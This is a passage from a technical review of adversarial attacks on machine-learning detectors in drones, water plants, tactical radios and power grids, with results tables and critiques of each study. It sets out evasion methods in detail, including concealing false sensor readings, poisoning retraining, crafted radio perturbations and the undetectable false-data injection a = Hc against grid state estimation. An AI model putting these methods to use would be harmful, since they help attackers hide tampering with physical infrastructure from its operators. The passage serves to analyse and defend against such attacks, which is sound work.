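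These results come from staged attacks on two test networks, and better anomaly detectors exist. Still, they are good evidence that neither near-perfect scores on known attacks nor resistance to small changes shows that a detector will catch new attacks.

### Evading a drone's intrusion detector

*Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, by Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues at Florida State University and Tennessee Tech, studied detectors that combine network and flight data, using recordings of a small DJI Tello EDU drone. One computer acted as the ground station and logged the flight, while another recorded wireless traffic and injected attacks. In the malicious flights, false data changed the drone's position estimate and diverted the drone. Each sample combined 31 flight features, such as velocity and orientation, with 34 network features, such as signal quality.

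The team trained five classifiers and tested them against both kinds of black-box attack, transfer and query. For the transfer attacks, they trained the substitute model on a separate public dataset recorded with the same type of drone. The table shows the share of malicious samples that each classifier detected.

| Classifier | No evasion | Transfer: fast gradient | Transfer: C&W | Query: boundary | Query: ZOO |
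|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Support vector machine | 95.9% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Feedforward network | 99.4% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 47.5% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 99.6% | 68.6% | 34.8% | 39.3% | 32.0% |

Aboelmagd and colleagues say that query attacks reduced detection by up to 67% more than transfer attacks. But that number matches the LSTM's fall from 99.6% with no evasion to 32.0% under a query attack. The largest gap between the averages for query and transfer attacks is about 16 percentage points, also for the LSTM. The boundary attack was the weakest of the four against the feedforward network.

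The random forest's collapse probably reflects how this forest was built more than a weakness of random forests in general. It had five trees with at most two levels of decisions each, whereas Zaro's forest had 100 trees and its performance barely changed under attack. The two studies also used different data and set different limits on the attacker.

The columns also may not be comparable. The convolutional network's false-alarm rate ranges from 0.2% to 39.5% across the tests, but altering malicious samples can't change how a fixed detector treats normal ones. The normal samples, the model or its threshold must therefore have differed between tests.

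The attacks altered feature vectors, and the study reports no test on a live flight. Its equations put no limit on which features may change, although a drone's position, velocity and orientation depend on one another. They also start from a benign sample. If the experiments did too, some of the "missed attacks" may never have threatened a flight. An attacker who relies on queries would also need to see the detector's output, and there is no reason for a drone to broadcast it. The results suggest that these classifiers are fragile, but not that someone could divert a drone unnoticed.

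### Detectors that watch an industrial process

A water plant's sensors report to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that run pumps and valves. The PLCs pass the readings to a supervisory system, where an anomaly detector can check whether they are consistent with each other. An attacker who controls the link from a PLC can replace its readings directly. Because the detector uses the readings themselves as features, altering the traffic is largely the same as altering the features. To evade the detector, however, a false tank level must also be consistent with flows and pressures reported by equipment the attacker doesn't control.

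Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied how well an attacker could hide physical tampering under this limit. They used a simulated water network with 43 variables and data from a real test installation with 82 sensors. The detector was an autoencoder. They compared three ways of hiding:

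- replaying readings from an earlier, normal day;
- adjusting the readings with full knowledge of the detector;
- training a separate neural network on normal readings, without access to the detector, to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

The table shows the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged.

| Readings the attacker can alter | Method | Simulated network | Real installation |
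|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | Knows the detector | 14% | 7% |
| All | Separate network | 14% | 31% |
| One PLC's | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| One PLC's | Knows the detector | 34% | 12% |
| One PLC's | Separate network | 34% | 36% |

Replay works almost perfectly if the attacker controls all the readings, because the detector then receives genuine normal data. Erba and colleagues conclude that it fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings, since the replayed values contradict the rest. Their results only partly support this. In the simulated network, replaying a few well-chosen sensors increased alarms, but replaying all the readings from one PLC reduced them.

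The strongest result for a limited attacker comes from the real installation, where an attacker who knew the detector altered four of the 82 sensors and reduced the share of time steps flagged from 68% to 12%. But an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating, so the remaining alarms could still expose a long attack.

The team also ran the detector live at the installation and tampered with the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the five attacks when they were not concealed, but none when either of the two new methods was used to hide them. This shows that false readings can be computed fast enough for a live attack, with the separate network taking about 5 milliseconds per step. The test is weaker evidence about a real intrusion, because the team only simulated replacing the readings and assumed that the attacker controlled all of them.

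Later studies varied the attacker's abilities. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes work by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid attacks on another water installation by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. The paper's own attack changes when sensor reports arrive but not the values in them, so checking the values against physical laws may not expose it. *Baiting AI* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to disturb a process while staying below the alarm threshold, and to act when the detector is least likely to react.

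Comparing two records of the same process could reveal manipulation that doesn't appear in one of them. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) reconstructs sensor values from a plant's network traffic. Its test cases include attacks where the supervisory records look normal but the records closer to the equipment show the manipulation. The comparison helps only if the attacker can't alter both records.

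Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, using nine kinds of disturbance. On the real loop, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the best older statistical method flagged essentially every affected reading for seven of the nine disturbances. The better of the two neural detectors flagged no more than 12% of affected readings for any disturbance, although it had flagged at least 89% for two disturbances in the simulator. No detector caught replayed readings on either process.

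The detectors also had different weaknesses. One that looked for sudden changes scored a sensor frozen at a false value as less anomalous than a healthy one, because healthy readings always contain some noise. A method based on principal component analysis, which learns how readings normally vary together, separated the same frozen values from normal data perfectly. It is therefore better to combine detectors that measure different things than several that measure the same thing.

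Blakely's disturbances were not designed to evade any particular detector, so the older methods' success doesn't show that they would withstand an attacker like the one in Erba and colleagues' study. The test period also overlapped with the training data, which may have affected the neural detectors differently from the others.

### When the detector keeps learning

Network traffic drifts over time, as a plant's signals do. When Zaro trained three of the classifiers on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic from the same recordings, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. On a network with a million flows a day, that adds 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms. Operators therefore have good reason to retrain the classifiers, even though an attacker can exploit retraining.

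Suppose a simplified detector accepts any temperature within 2 °C of a running average, and each day moves the average 5% of the way toward the latest reading. An attacker who always reports a value at the top of the accepted range raises the average by 0.1 °C a day. After 100 days, the detector accepts a temperature 10 °C above the original average without ever having raised an alarm.

Attack data can also enter the training set when an attack goes unnoticed. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 anomaly detectors for a water treatment testbed after mixing attack readings into their supposedly normal training data. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the training data cut the score of the best detector,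 a neural network, from 0.88 to 0.44. Three methods that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data lost more than half of their scores.

Four simpler methods, including principal component analysis, lost at most 0.07 even when the added readings reached 10%. The most stable detector, an isolation forest, missed 42% of attack readings even with clean training data, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a detector. The tests also favoured the defender, because the researchers reset each detector's threshold using clean, correctly labelled data, which a plant may not have if its archive contains an unnoticed intrusion.

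Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector once, so their results don't measure the slow shift in the temperature example. They cite work by Kravchik and colleagues on poisoning industrial detectors that learn continuously.

Flooding can make retraining more dangerous. If analysts dismiss hundreds of similar alarms as harmless and those decisions become training labels, the next version of the detector learns to ignore the pattern. An attacker could first send harmless traffic that triggers the alarm, wait for the retraining, and then use the same pattern in a real attack. Before replacing a detector, operators can test the new version on a fixed set of past attacks kept out of the training data. This would show whether the new version no longer detects a known attack, but it would not reveal a new attack that the detector has learned to ignore.

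## Tactical radios that classify signals with neural networks

Before a radio has any packets for an intrusion detector to inspect, it has to decide which frequencies are free, what kind of signal it is receiving, who sent it, and how to respond to jamming. Engineers traditionally wrote rules for these decisions, and researchers now train neural networks to make them.

Most research on attacks concerns modulation classification. Modulation is the way a transmitter encodes bits on a radio wave by changing the wave's strength, phase or frequency, and a modulation classifier identifies the method an unknown transmitter uses. The task originated in military use and has spread to civil work such as finding illegal transmissions (*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, 2025). Military interception systems and reactive jammers, which transmit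 only when they detect a signal worth blocking, typically classify the modulation early on and then act on the result (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, 2022).

Networks for the other decisions are similar. *LibIQ* (2025) classifies radio samples in real time to detect interference and help radio networks share spectrum. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that recognise a transmitter by the slight signal distortions caused by small manufacturing differences in its oscillators and amplifiers. In *SAJD* (2025), a network detects whether interference is present, and its output can change the modulation and error correction, for example to a slower scheme that tolerates more noise.

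Radios on the same network seldom need a modulation classifier, because they agree on the modulation in advance or the transmitter announces it. The classifier is mainly useful to a listener who has not been told the modulation. Whoever attacks the neural network may therefore be protecting their own communications from such a listener.

### From a radio wave to pairs of numbers

A receiver describes a radio signal with two slowly changing quantities, called in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q):

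$$r(t) = I(t)\cos(2\pi f t) - Q(t)\sin(2\pi f t)$$

Here f is the frequency the radio is tuned to. The receiver separates I from Q by comparing the signal with cosine and sine waves that it generates, and records both values many times a second. The wave's strength is √(I² + Q²), and its phase is the angle of the point (I, Q).

Plotted on a graph, the pairs form a pattern that depends on the modulation. QPSK uses four points, each standing for two bits. 8PSK uses eight points on a circle, and 64-QAM uses a grid of 64. Noise spreads each point into a cloud, and the signal's path to the receiver rotates the whole pattern.

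The classifier receives a short sequence of these pairs. In RadioML 2016.10a, a widely used public dataset, each example has 128 pairs, so the network takes in 256 numbers. It returns a score for each of 11 modulations. Sandler and colleagues used a newer version of the dataset with 1,024 pairs per example and 24 modulations. Without any attack, their network was right 82.5% of the time in low noise and 51.2% of the time when the noise was as strong as the signal.

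### How strong is the perturbation?

In radio, the natural limit on a perturbation is its power. Engineers express power ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, introduced two ratios that later studies adopted:

$$\text{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{perturbation}}}{P_{\text{signal}}} \qquad\qquad \text{PNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{perturbation}}}{P_{\text{noise}}} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR}$$

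SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, also in decibels. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise, the PNR is 0 dB, so the perturbation has the same power as the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson regard a perturbation at or below that level as nearly imperceptible to the receiver.

Both ratios describe power at the receiver, which can differ greatly from the power the attacker has to transmit. If the attacker's signal and the genuine one fade equally before reaching the receiver, the attacker needs a tenth of the genuine transmitter's power to achieve a PSR of −10 dB. If the attacker's path loses 20 dB more, as it would in open space at ten times the distance, the attacker needs a hundred times as much, which is ten times the genuine transmitter's power and may require a large amplifier.

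### Perturbations added inside a computer

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a convolutional network trained on RadioML. They worked entirely in simulation and added the perturbations directly to the classifier's input. When they had full knowledge of the network and computed a separate perturbation for each signal, perturbations no stronger than the noise could make the network misclassify every example.

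That attacker has to know the signal before it arrives. To remove this requirement, Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on most signals. They took a random subset of signals, computed the direction in which each was easiest to disturb, and kept the direction these had most in common. At a PSR of −10 dB, the universal perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy and did far more damage than random noise of the same power.

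A pattern designed using a substitute network with a different architecture, then shifted in time by a random amount, was about as effective as the white-box version. The random shift matters because an attacker can't normally align a transmission with someone else's to within one sample. At ten million samples a second, one sample lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which a radio wave travels 30 m.

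### What the radio path does to a crafted signal

Adding the perturbation directly to the input leaves out the journey through the air. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, included it. For each sample, the receiver gets

$$r = h_t\,x + h_a\,d + n$$

where x is the genuine signal, d is the perturbation and n is noise. The factors h_t and h_a are complex numbers that describe how the two paths weaken and rotate the signals. The attacker chooses d, but the classifier receives h_a d. If the path rotates the perturbation by a quarter turn, a change meant for I ends up in Q and no longer pushes the classifier in the intended direction.

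Sadeghi and Larsson's signal-specific attack had almost no effect at low power once the simulation included the path. Kim and colleagues restored much of the effect by multiplying the perturbation by the complex conjugate of h_a, which cancels the rotation and puts more power into the samples that the path carries well. Dividing by h_a also cancels the rotation, but it puts the most power where the path is worst, and it performed poorly. The longer version of the study, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), explains that the simulated path loss represents cellular radio in a city.

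Knowing the path helped attackers more than knowing the signal. An attacker who knew the exact path but had only 40 earlier signals to work from did better than attackers who knew only how such paths behave on average. But the path is hard to learn remotely. A radio path is nearly the same in both directions, so an attacker can estimate it by listening to the target transmit, but not if the target only receives. Movement makes the path even harder to estimate, because at 5 GHz a 3 cm change in its length rotates the signal by half a turn.

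Sandler and colleagues tested perturbations in real transmissions between two software-defined radios 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m) apart. The team randomly rotated the example signals used to design its universal perturbations, to make them less sensitive to the transmission path. The attack still worked after transmission. At 4 feet, accuracy was lower than in simulation by 5.4% on unaltered signals and 3.7% on perturbed ones.

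This is good evidence that such perturbations can survive a short, clean path, but it doesn't show that they can survive a long or noisy one. When the same team added enough noise after the perturbation in simulation, the universal versions had no more effect than the noise itself.

A cable also synchronised the two radios' clocks. At 5 GHz, separate clocks that differ by one part in a million produce a 5 kHz frequency offset, which rotates a signal's phase by about half a turn over 1,024 samples at ten million samples a second. If the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, both rotate together. A perturbation from a separate device would drift relative to the signal.

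Sandler and colleagues report sending perturbations from a separate device, a method they call smart jamming. They suggest that one well-equipped drone could hide the signals of a whole swarm. The ratio of perturbation power to signal power would then vary from drone to drone. Suppose the perturbation reaches the listener 10 dB below the signal of a drone flying beside the one that sends it. The signal of a drone at half that distance from the listener arrives 6 dB stronger, so the perturbation is 16 dB below it and may no longer work.

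### Hiding one's own modulation

Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, let the transmitter perturb its own signal. This avoids most of the remote attacker's problems, because the transmitter knows the signal exactly, needs no synchronisation and sends the perturbation along the same path as the signal. But the intended receiver, which has no information about the perturbation, must still be able to decode the message.

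The study simulated eight modulations with random noise but no fading or reflections. The perturbation contained about 7% of the signal's energy, a PSR of −11.5 dB. The table shows how often an eavesdropper's neural network recognised each modulation at an SNR of 20 dB when the transmitter had access to that network's internals.

| Modulation | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|
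| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96% |
| 8PSK | 99% | 2% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | 100% | 7% |
| PAM4 | 100% | 10% |
| 16-QAM | 48% | 38% |
| 64-QAM | 53% | 38% |

The average fell from 87% to 33%, but the effect varied widely by modulation. QPSK transmitters became almost unrecognisable, while CPFSK transmitters gained almost no protection. Random noise of the same size barely affected the eavesdropper. A perturbation designed against a separately trained network worked about as well as the white-box one at moderate noise levels, but was less effective than the white-box one as the signal became cleaner.

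The number of bit errors at the partner's receiver also depends on the modulation. In a test with perturbations of various sizes, QPSK, BPSK, GFSK and CPFSK had no bit errors, but 64-QAM had many because its points are close together and a small shift turns one into another. Hameed and colleagues eliminated these errors at an SNR of 16 dB or more by also optimising to reduce bit errors and by adding redundancy. The redundancy cuts the amount of data sent by a quarter.

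Better training restores much of the eavesdropper's lost accuracy. After training on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest, the eavesdropper recognised more than 60% of signals, even against an idealised transmitter that had exact information about the noise at the eavesdropper's receiver. It had not trained on any perturbed signals, and doing so would presumably have helped it further. The transmitter can respond with larger perturbations and more redundancy, but this slows the link.

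A wrong label also doesn't protect the message for long. An eavesdropper with a recording can try all eight modulations, so encryption remains necessary. The perturbation is more useful against a reactive jammer, which has to decide during the transmission.

### Recognising a transmitter by its hardware

The traits that identify a transmitter are much subtler than its modulation, so they may be easier to disturb, and Ma and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They recorded signals from ten devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors, with the receiver two metres away. They added perturbations to the recordings in software. At a PSR of −30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power, the accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 97.6% to 5.2%. Noise of equal power had hardly any effect.

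The paper also reports a slightly higher success rate for the same attack at −54 dB, although it finds that success rises with power. The lowest power at which the attack works is therefore uncertain.

An intruder needs the network to mistake its device for a specific other one, which is harder than causing just any misidentification. When the perturbation's power was −30 dB relative to the signal, only 21.3% of packets passed for the target device. The rate rose to 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB, where the perturbation had nearly a third of the signal's power. These attacks used full knowledge of the network and a separate perturbation for each packet.

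Universal perturbations were more practical but gave the attacker less control. They caused errors on 81.7% of packets when unfamiliar devices, a different network and other realistic complications were combined. Their success rate levelled off at about 90% because, at high power, the network classified every packet as coming from the same device, and a tenth of the packets did come from it.

Ma and colleagues describe their digital tests as a worst case. They altered the spectrogram that the receiver computes from the signal, not the radio wave. As with altered traffic features, an attacker would still have to find a radio wave that produces the altered spectrogram. The power ratios may therefore not hold over the air, where the perturbation might need to be much stronger.

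### Changing the data instead of the signal

An attacker inside the network can attack without transmitting a radio signal. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), different suppliers provide parts of a mobile base station, and a controller runs third-party applications that adjust the network. For *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) built a test network that transmitted over the air. One application used a neural network to detect jamming from spectrograms. The attacker was a malicious application, or an intruder exploiting lax permissions, that could read and alter the stored spectrograms.

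The attacker first observed the detector's inputs and outputs and used them to train copies of it. Using the most accurate copy to compute a separate perturbation for each spectrogram took four seconds, but the controller has to respond in under one, so 87.5% of the spectrograms would have gone through unaltered. A universal perturbation, prepared in advance, avoided this delay and reduced the detector's accuracy to 37.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

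This took a large perturbation. At a fifth of the maximum size, the detector was still 98.8% accurate. Gajjar and colleagues also measured the effect on the network, which most studies of radio classifiers don't do. When a jammer was active but its detection was suppressed, the base station kept a fixed modulation instead of adapting, so more data blocks failed and throughput fell.

The result reflects a weakness in permissions more than one in neural networks. An attacker who can overwrite spectrograms might copy in an old one recorded without interference, which would fool a conventional detector just as easily. Giving each application read-only access to data it has no reason to change would prevent this overwriting, unless the attacker also compromises the controller.

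### When is a crafted signal better than noise?

An ordinary jammer transmits noise and needs to know only the frequency. The crafted perturbations did more damage than noise of equal power wherever researchers compared the two. As a control, Sandler and colleagues shuffled the values of a universal perturbation in simulation, which kept its power but destroyed its shape. The shuffled perturbation lost nearly all its effect.

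The comparison is still somewhat unfair to jamming. Noise 10 dB below the signal does little harm to most links, so a jammer would turn up the power until the link failed. It would be more informative to hold the damage constant and compare how much power each method needs. The comparison would also depend on the attacker's goal, since jamming stops the message and may disrupt the jammer's own side, while a crafted perturbation leaves the message readable and disrupts only a machine trying to classify it.

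The advantage also shrinks when the attacker knows less. A perturbation designed for one signal is the most efficient, but a separate attacker would have to receive the signal, compute the perturbation and transmit it before the signal ended. At ten million samples a second, 1,024 samples last about a tenth of a millisecond. Such an attacker is therefore limited to universal perturbations, which are weaker. Against one of Ma and colleagues' networks, at −40 dB, signal-specific perturbations succeeded nearly every time and universal ones about 60% of the time. An unknown signal path and noise at the receiver reduce the advantage further.

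An attacker can save more power by timing its transmissions well than by carefully shaping its signal. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier attack that transmits only during the short period when a radio checks whether a frequency is free. If that check takes up 5% of the time, the attacker uses 13 dB less power on average than a continuous jammer, and a simple burst of energy may be enough to make a free frequency look busy.

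A crafted signal is therefore most useful to a transmitter hiding its own modulation, and much less attractive to a distant attacker who doesn't know the path to the receiver and could use the same amplifier to transmit noise instead.

### Radios in service

These experiments used simulated signals, laboratory radios, cheap commercial sensors or a test mobile network, and none tested a military radio in service. To estimate the risk to a fielded radio, an outsider would need to know whether it uses a neural network to classify signals, what signals its makers trained the network on, and whether they started from a public model. Such a model could contain a backdoor, a threat that *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) examines.

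How the radio uses the classification matters just as much. Like a car's tracker, a jammer that waits for several consistent classifications is harder to trigger falsely but easier to keep from transmitting. An interception system that sends uncertain signals to a human analyst takes longer to process them but does not lose them. The networks in these studies were small and trained for one task, so the results may not apply to large models pretrained on many kinds of signal.

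### Defences for signal classifiers

Training on more varied signals is an attractive defence because it also improves accuracy when there is no attack. When Hameed and colleagues trained their eavesdropper on data from all 21 noise levels, it recognised about 95% of unperturbed signals in low noise, up from roughly 90%.

Adversarial training adds perturbed signals with correct labels to the training data. Gajjar and colleagues report that their attack on the jamming detector in the open network still worked against adversarial training and against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's confidence scores.

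Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee of robustness rather than a test result. The receiver adds random noise to many copies of a signal, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If enough of the copies receive the same label, no perturbation below a certain energy can change the majority. This guarantee suits radio better than images because a radio attacker is limited by energy. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) combines the method with filtering for modulation classifiers.

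The guarantee is small, however. For a signal made up of m numbers, the strongest perturbation it covers is

$$\text{PSR}_{\max} = \text{NSR} + 10\log_{10}\frac{\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^2}{m}$$

where NSR is the power of the added noise relative to the signal, in decibels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Take a signal of 256 numbers, added noise at −10 dB and 99% agreement among the copies. The guarantee then covers perturbations up to about −27 dB, a five-hundredth of the signal's power. To cover Sadeghi and Larsson's −10 dB perturbation with the same agreement, the receiver would have to add noise nearly five times as strong as the signal. A modulation classifier would seldom be right in that much noise, let alone reach 99% agreement.

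Many newer proposals try to clean the signal or detect the attack. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) removes perturbations before classification, and *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) builds a warning signal into the classifier. The latter also cites a hybrid scheme that protects the classifier both during training and while it runs. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) deals with attacks and changing radio conditions together, which is sensible because a tactical radio may face both at once. Sandler and colleagues warn that defences that stop one attack often fail against a modified version of it.

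A receiver that can demodulate a signal can also check the classifier's output independently of the neural network. It can decode the signal using the modulation that the classifier suggests and test whether the result is consistent with the error-correcting code. If it isn't, the receiver can try the next most likely modulation. This works only when the receiver knows the code, which a friendly radio would but an eavesdropper might not. It also takes time, which a reactive jammer may not have.

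## Power grids: false measurements and the detectors that look for them

The control centre of a power grid can check its meter readings because it receives more readings than it needs and the laws of electricity relate them to one another. A radio receiver similarly uses the redundancy in an error-correcting code to check a decoded signal. An attacker can still pass the grid's check by altering the readings in a way that is consistent with the laws of electricity. Researchers therefore proposed neural networks as a second check, and other researchers then found ways to evade them.

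### From meter readings to the state of the grid

A grid consists of junctions, called buses, and the lines between them. The voltage at every bus oscillates 50 or 60 times a second. The phase angle of a bus describes how far its oscillation is ahead of or behind that of a chosen reference bus. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind. The voltages and phase angles at all the buses make up the state of the grid. Anyone who knows the state can calculate the power flow on every line.

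Most meters record power instead of phase angle, and every meter has a small error. State estimation uses these readings to calculate the grid's most likely state. Operators use the estimate to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed, and may change a generator's output in advance. Other software uses the estimate to compute electricity prices.

The simplest version assumes that every voltage is at its normal level and that the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends. Engineers call this the DC model, although the grid still carries alternating current. The readings then follow a linear equation:

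$$z = Hx + e$$

Here z lists the m readings, x lists the n unknown phase angles and e lists the meter errors. The matrix H describes which lines connect which buses and how easily each line carries power. The least-squares estimate is

$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z$$

where W gives each meter a weight of one divided by the variance of its error, so accurate meters count for more.

The residual r = z − Hx̂ is the difference between the actual readings and the readings that the estimated state would produce. A broken meter usually contradicts its neighbours and makes the residual large. A common test for bad data squares each meter's residual, divides it by the variance σᵢ² of that meter's error and adds up the results:

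$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The control centre raises an alarm if J exceeds a threshold that ordinary meter errors seldom reach.

### An attack on three buses

A simple example is a grid with three buses, where a line with a constant of 1 joins each pair. Bus 1 is the reference, so its phase angle is zero, and the unknowns are the other two phase angles, x₂ and x₃. The flows are −x₂ from bus 1 to bus 2, −x₃ from bus 1 to bus 3, and x₂ − x₃ from bus 2 to bus 3. The first and third flows therefore always add up to the second.

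Suppose that x₂ is −0.2 and x₃ is −0.5, and that the three meters are equally accurate and happen to have no error. The table shows the estimator's results for the true readings and for two altered sets. The last column is the length of the residual, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Readings | Flow 1→2 | Flow 1→3 | Flow 2→3 | Estimated x₂ | Estimated x₃ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
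| True | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.200 | −0.500 | 0 |
| Second changed by −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.167 | −0.433 | 0.058 |
| Second and third changed by −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.200 | −0.400 | 0 |

Changing one reading creates a contradiction of 0.1, which the estimator spreads evenly over the three meters, so the operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is wrong. Changing a second reading by the same amount removes the contradiction, but the estimate of x₃ is then off by 0.1, and bus 3 appears to draw 0.6 units of power instead of 0.8.

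### Why the residual test can't detect it

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, introduced this attack for grids of any size. The proof, which they set out in the longer 2011 version, is short. The attacker chooses an error c for the estimated state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

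and the new residual is

$$r_a = z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The estimate moves by exactly c, and every meter's residual stays the same. In the three-bus grid, c = (0, 0.1) gives a = (0, −0.1, −0.1), the change in the last row of the table. Lowering the threshold doesn't help detect the attack, and neither does testing each meter's residual separately.

The attacker can also exploit the detector's tolerance for ordinary meter errors. If the alarm in the three-bus grid sounded at a residual of 0.05, changing the second reading alone by −0.08 would leave a residual of 0.046 and still move the estimate of x₃ by 0.053. Liu, Ning and Reiter show that when no perfectly consistent attack is available, this approach can inject only a limited error.

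### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacker needs H, and so must know how the grid is connected at that moment. Connections change with daily maintenance and unexpected faults, and normally only the control centre has the current configuration. The attacker also has to change the readings, either at the meters or on their way to the estimator. Many of the meters are inside protected substations.

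Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses and found that an attacker needed only four meters to falsify some part of each grid's estimated state. In their set-up, a bus with only one line affects exactly four readings: the flow at each end of the line and the power entering the grid at each of the two buses. The attack that needs the fewest meters therefore probably just misstates supply or demand at the edge of the grid. On the 300-bus grid, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker needed up to 27 to cause a specific error at one chosen bus and 60 to 140 to do so at ten.

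Those figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to compromise. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, the chance that an undetectable attack was possible was about 60% on the 300-bus grid and 10% on the 118-bus grid.

The operator can stop the attack by protecting certain meters from tampering. In the three-bus grid, if nobody can alter the first two meters, both components of c must be zero, which rules out the attack. In general, the operator has to protect at least as many well-chosen meters as there are unknowns, or roughly 300 on the largest test grid.

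Control centres can also use the full alternating-current (AC) equations, which include voltage levels and reactive power, the power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. The readings then depend on the state through a nonlinear function h, and a consistent attack has the form

$$a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$$

This depends on the current state as well as on the layout, whereas Hc depends only on the layout. On a line with no losses and constant voltage, for example, the flow is proportional to the sine of the angle difference. The pair of −0.1 changes would then leave a residual of about 0.004 in the three-bus grid. To leave no residual, the attacker would have to change the readings by −0.090 and −0.097, and would need to know the present angles to calculate those values. A residual of 0.004 would go unnoticed if the meters were typically off by 0.01, so the AC equations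 don't rule out small attacks planned with the linear model, though they matter more for large ones.

### Neural networks that estimate the state

AC state estimation repeats a calculation until the answer settles, which takes time and occasionally fails. A neural network trained on pairs of readings and states can estimate the state in one pass. Liu and Shu (2019), in *Adversarial False Data Injection Attack against Nonlinear AC State Estimation with ANN*, cite studies that found such networks more accurate than conventional methods, and then attack the networks.

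Each of three simulated grids, with 9, 14 and 30 buses, had its own trained network. The attacker knows the grid, the network and the alarm threshold, and looks for the change to the readings that moves some estimated phase angle as far as possible while keeping J below the threshold. The attacker can alter only a limited share of the meters, each by a limited percentage. The best search method was differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and repeatedly combines the better ones.

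An attack counted as a success if it caused an error of more than 1% in a voltage or 5% in a phase angle. About 80% of attacks succeeded when they changed the readings of 10% of the meters by up to 10%. On the 14-bus grid, every attack succeeded, even when attacks changed the readings of 5% of the meters by up to 2%.

This last result is hard to interpret, because the simulation follows a standard that allows a power meter to be off by 2%. Either the network is very fragile or the measure of success is too easy to meet. The second explanation is plausible, since a 5% error in an angle close to zero is tiny. On the 30-bus grid, attackers with 20% of the meters did worse than those with 10%. More meters can't make an attacker weaker, so the search must have missed better attacks, and the reported success rates for that grid are probably too low.

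Liu and Shu show that a neural estimator can be wrong without triggering the residual test, which was already true of conventional estimators. They didn't run the same attacks against a conventional estimator, so their results don't show that the neural one is easier to fool.

### Neural networks that look for false data

False readings that are consistent with one another may still not fit the grid's history. If bus 3 normally draws about 0.8 units on a weekday morning, a reading that implies 0.6 is suspicious even though the residual is zero. A detector trained on past readings can learn such patterns, as anomaly detectors in a water plant do. It is also cheap because it runs in the control centre and needs no new meters or stronger locks.

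Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, trained a detector of this kind on a simulated 118-bus grid with 186 readings. Half of the training examples contained false data of the form Hc. The detector caught 98.6% of the false sets of readings and classified 98.9% of all sets correctly, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. If it checked a new set every four seconds, it would raise about 170 false alarms a day.

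To evade the detector, an attacker has to fool a neural network and pass the residual test with the same readings. Li and colleagues wrote the second requirement as

$$B a = 0, \qquad B = H(H^T H)^{-1} H^T - I$$

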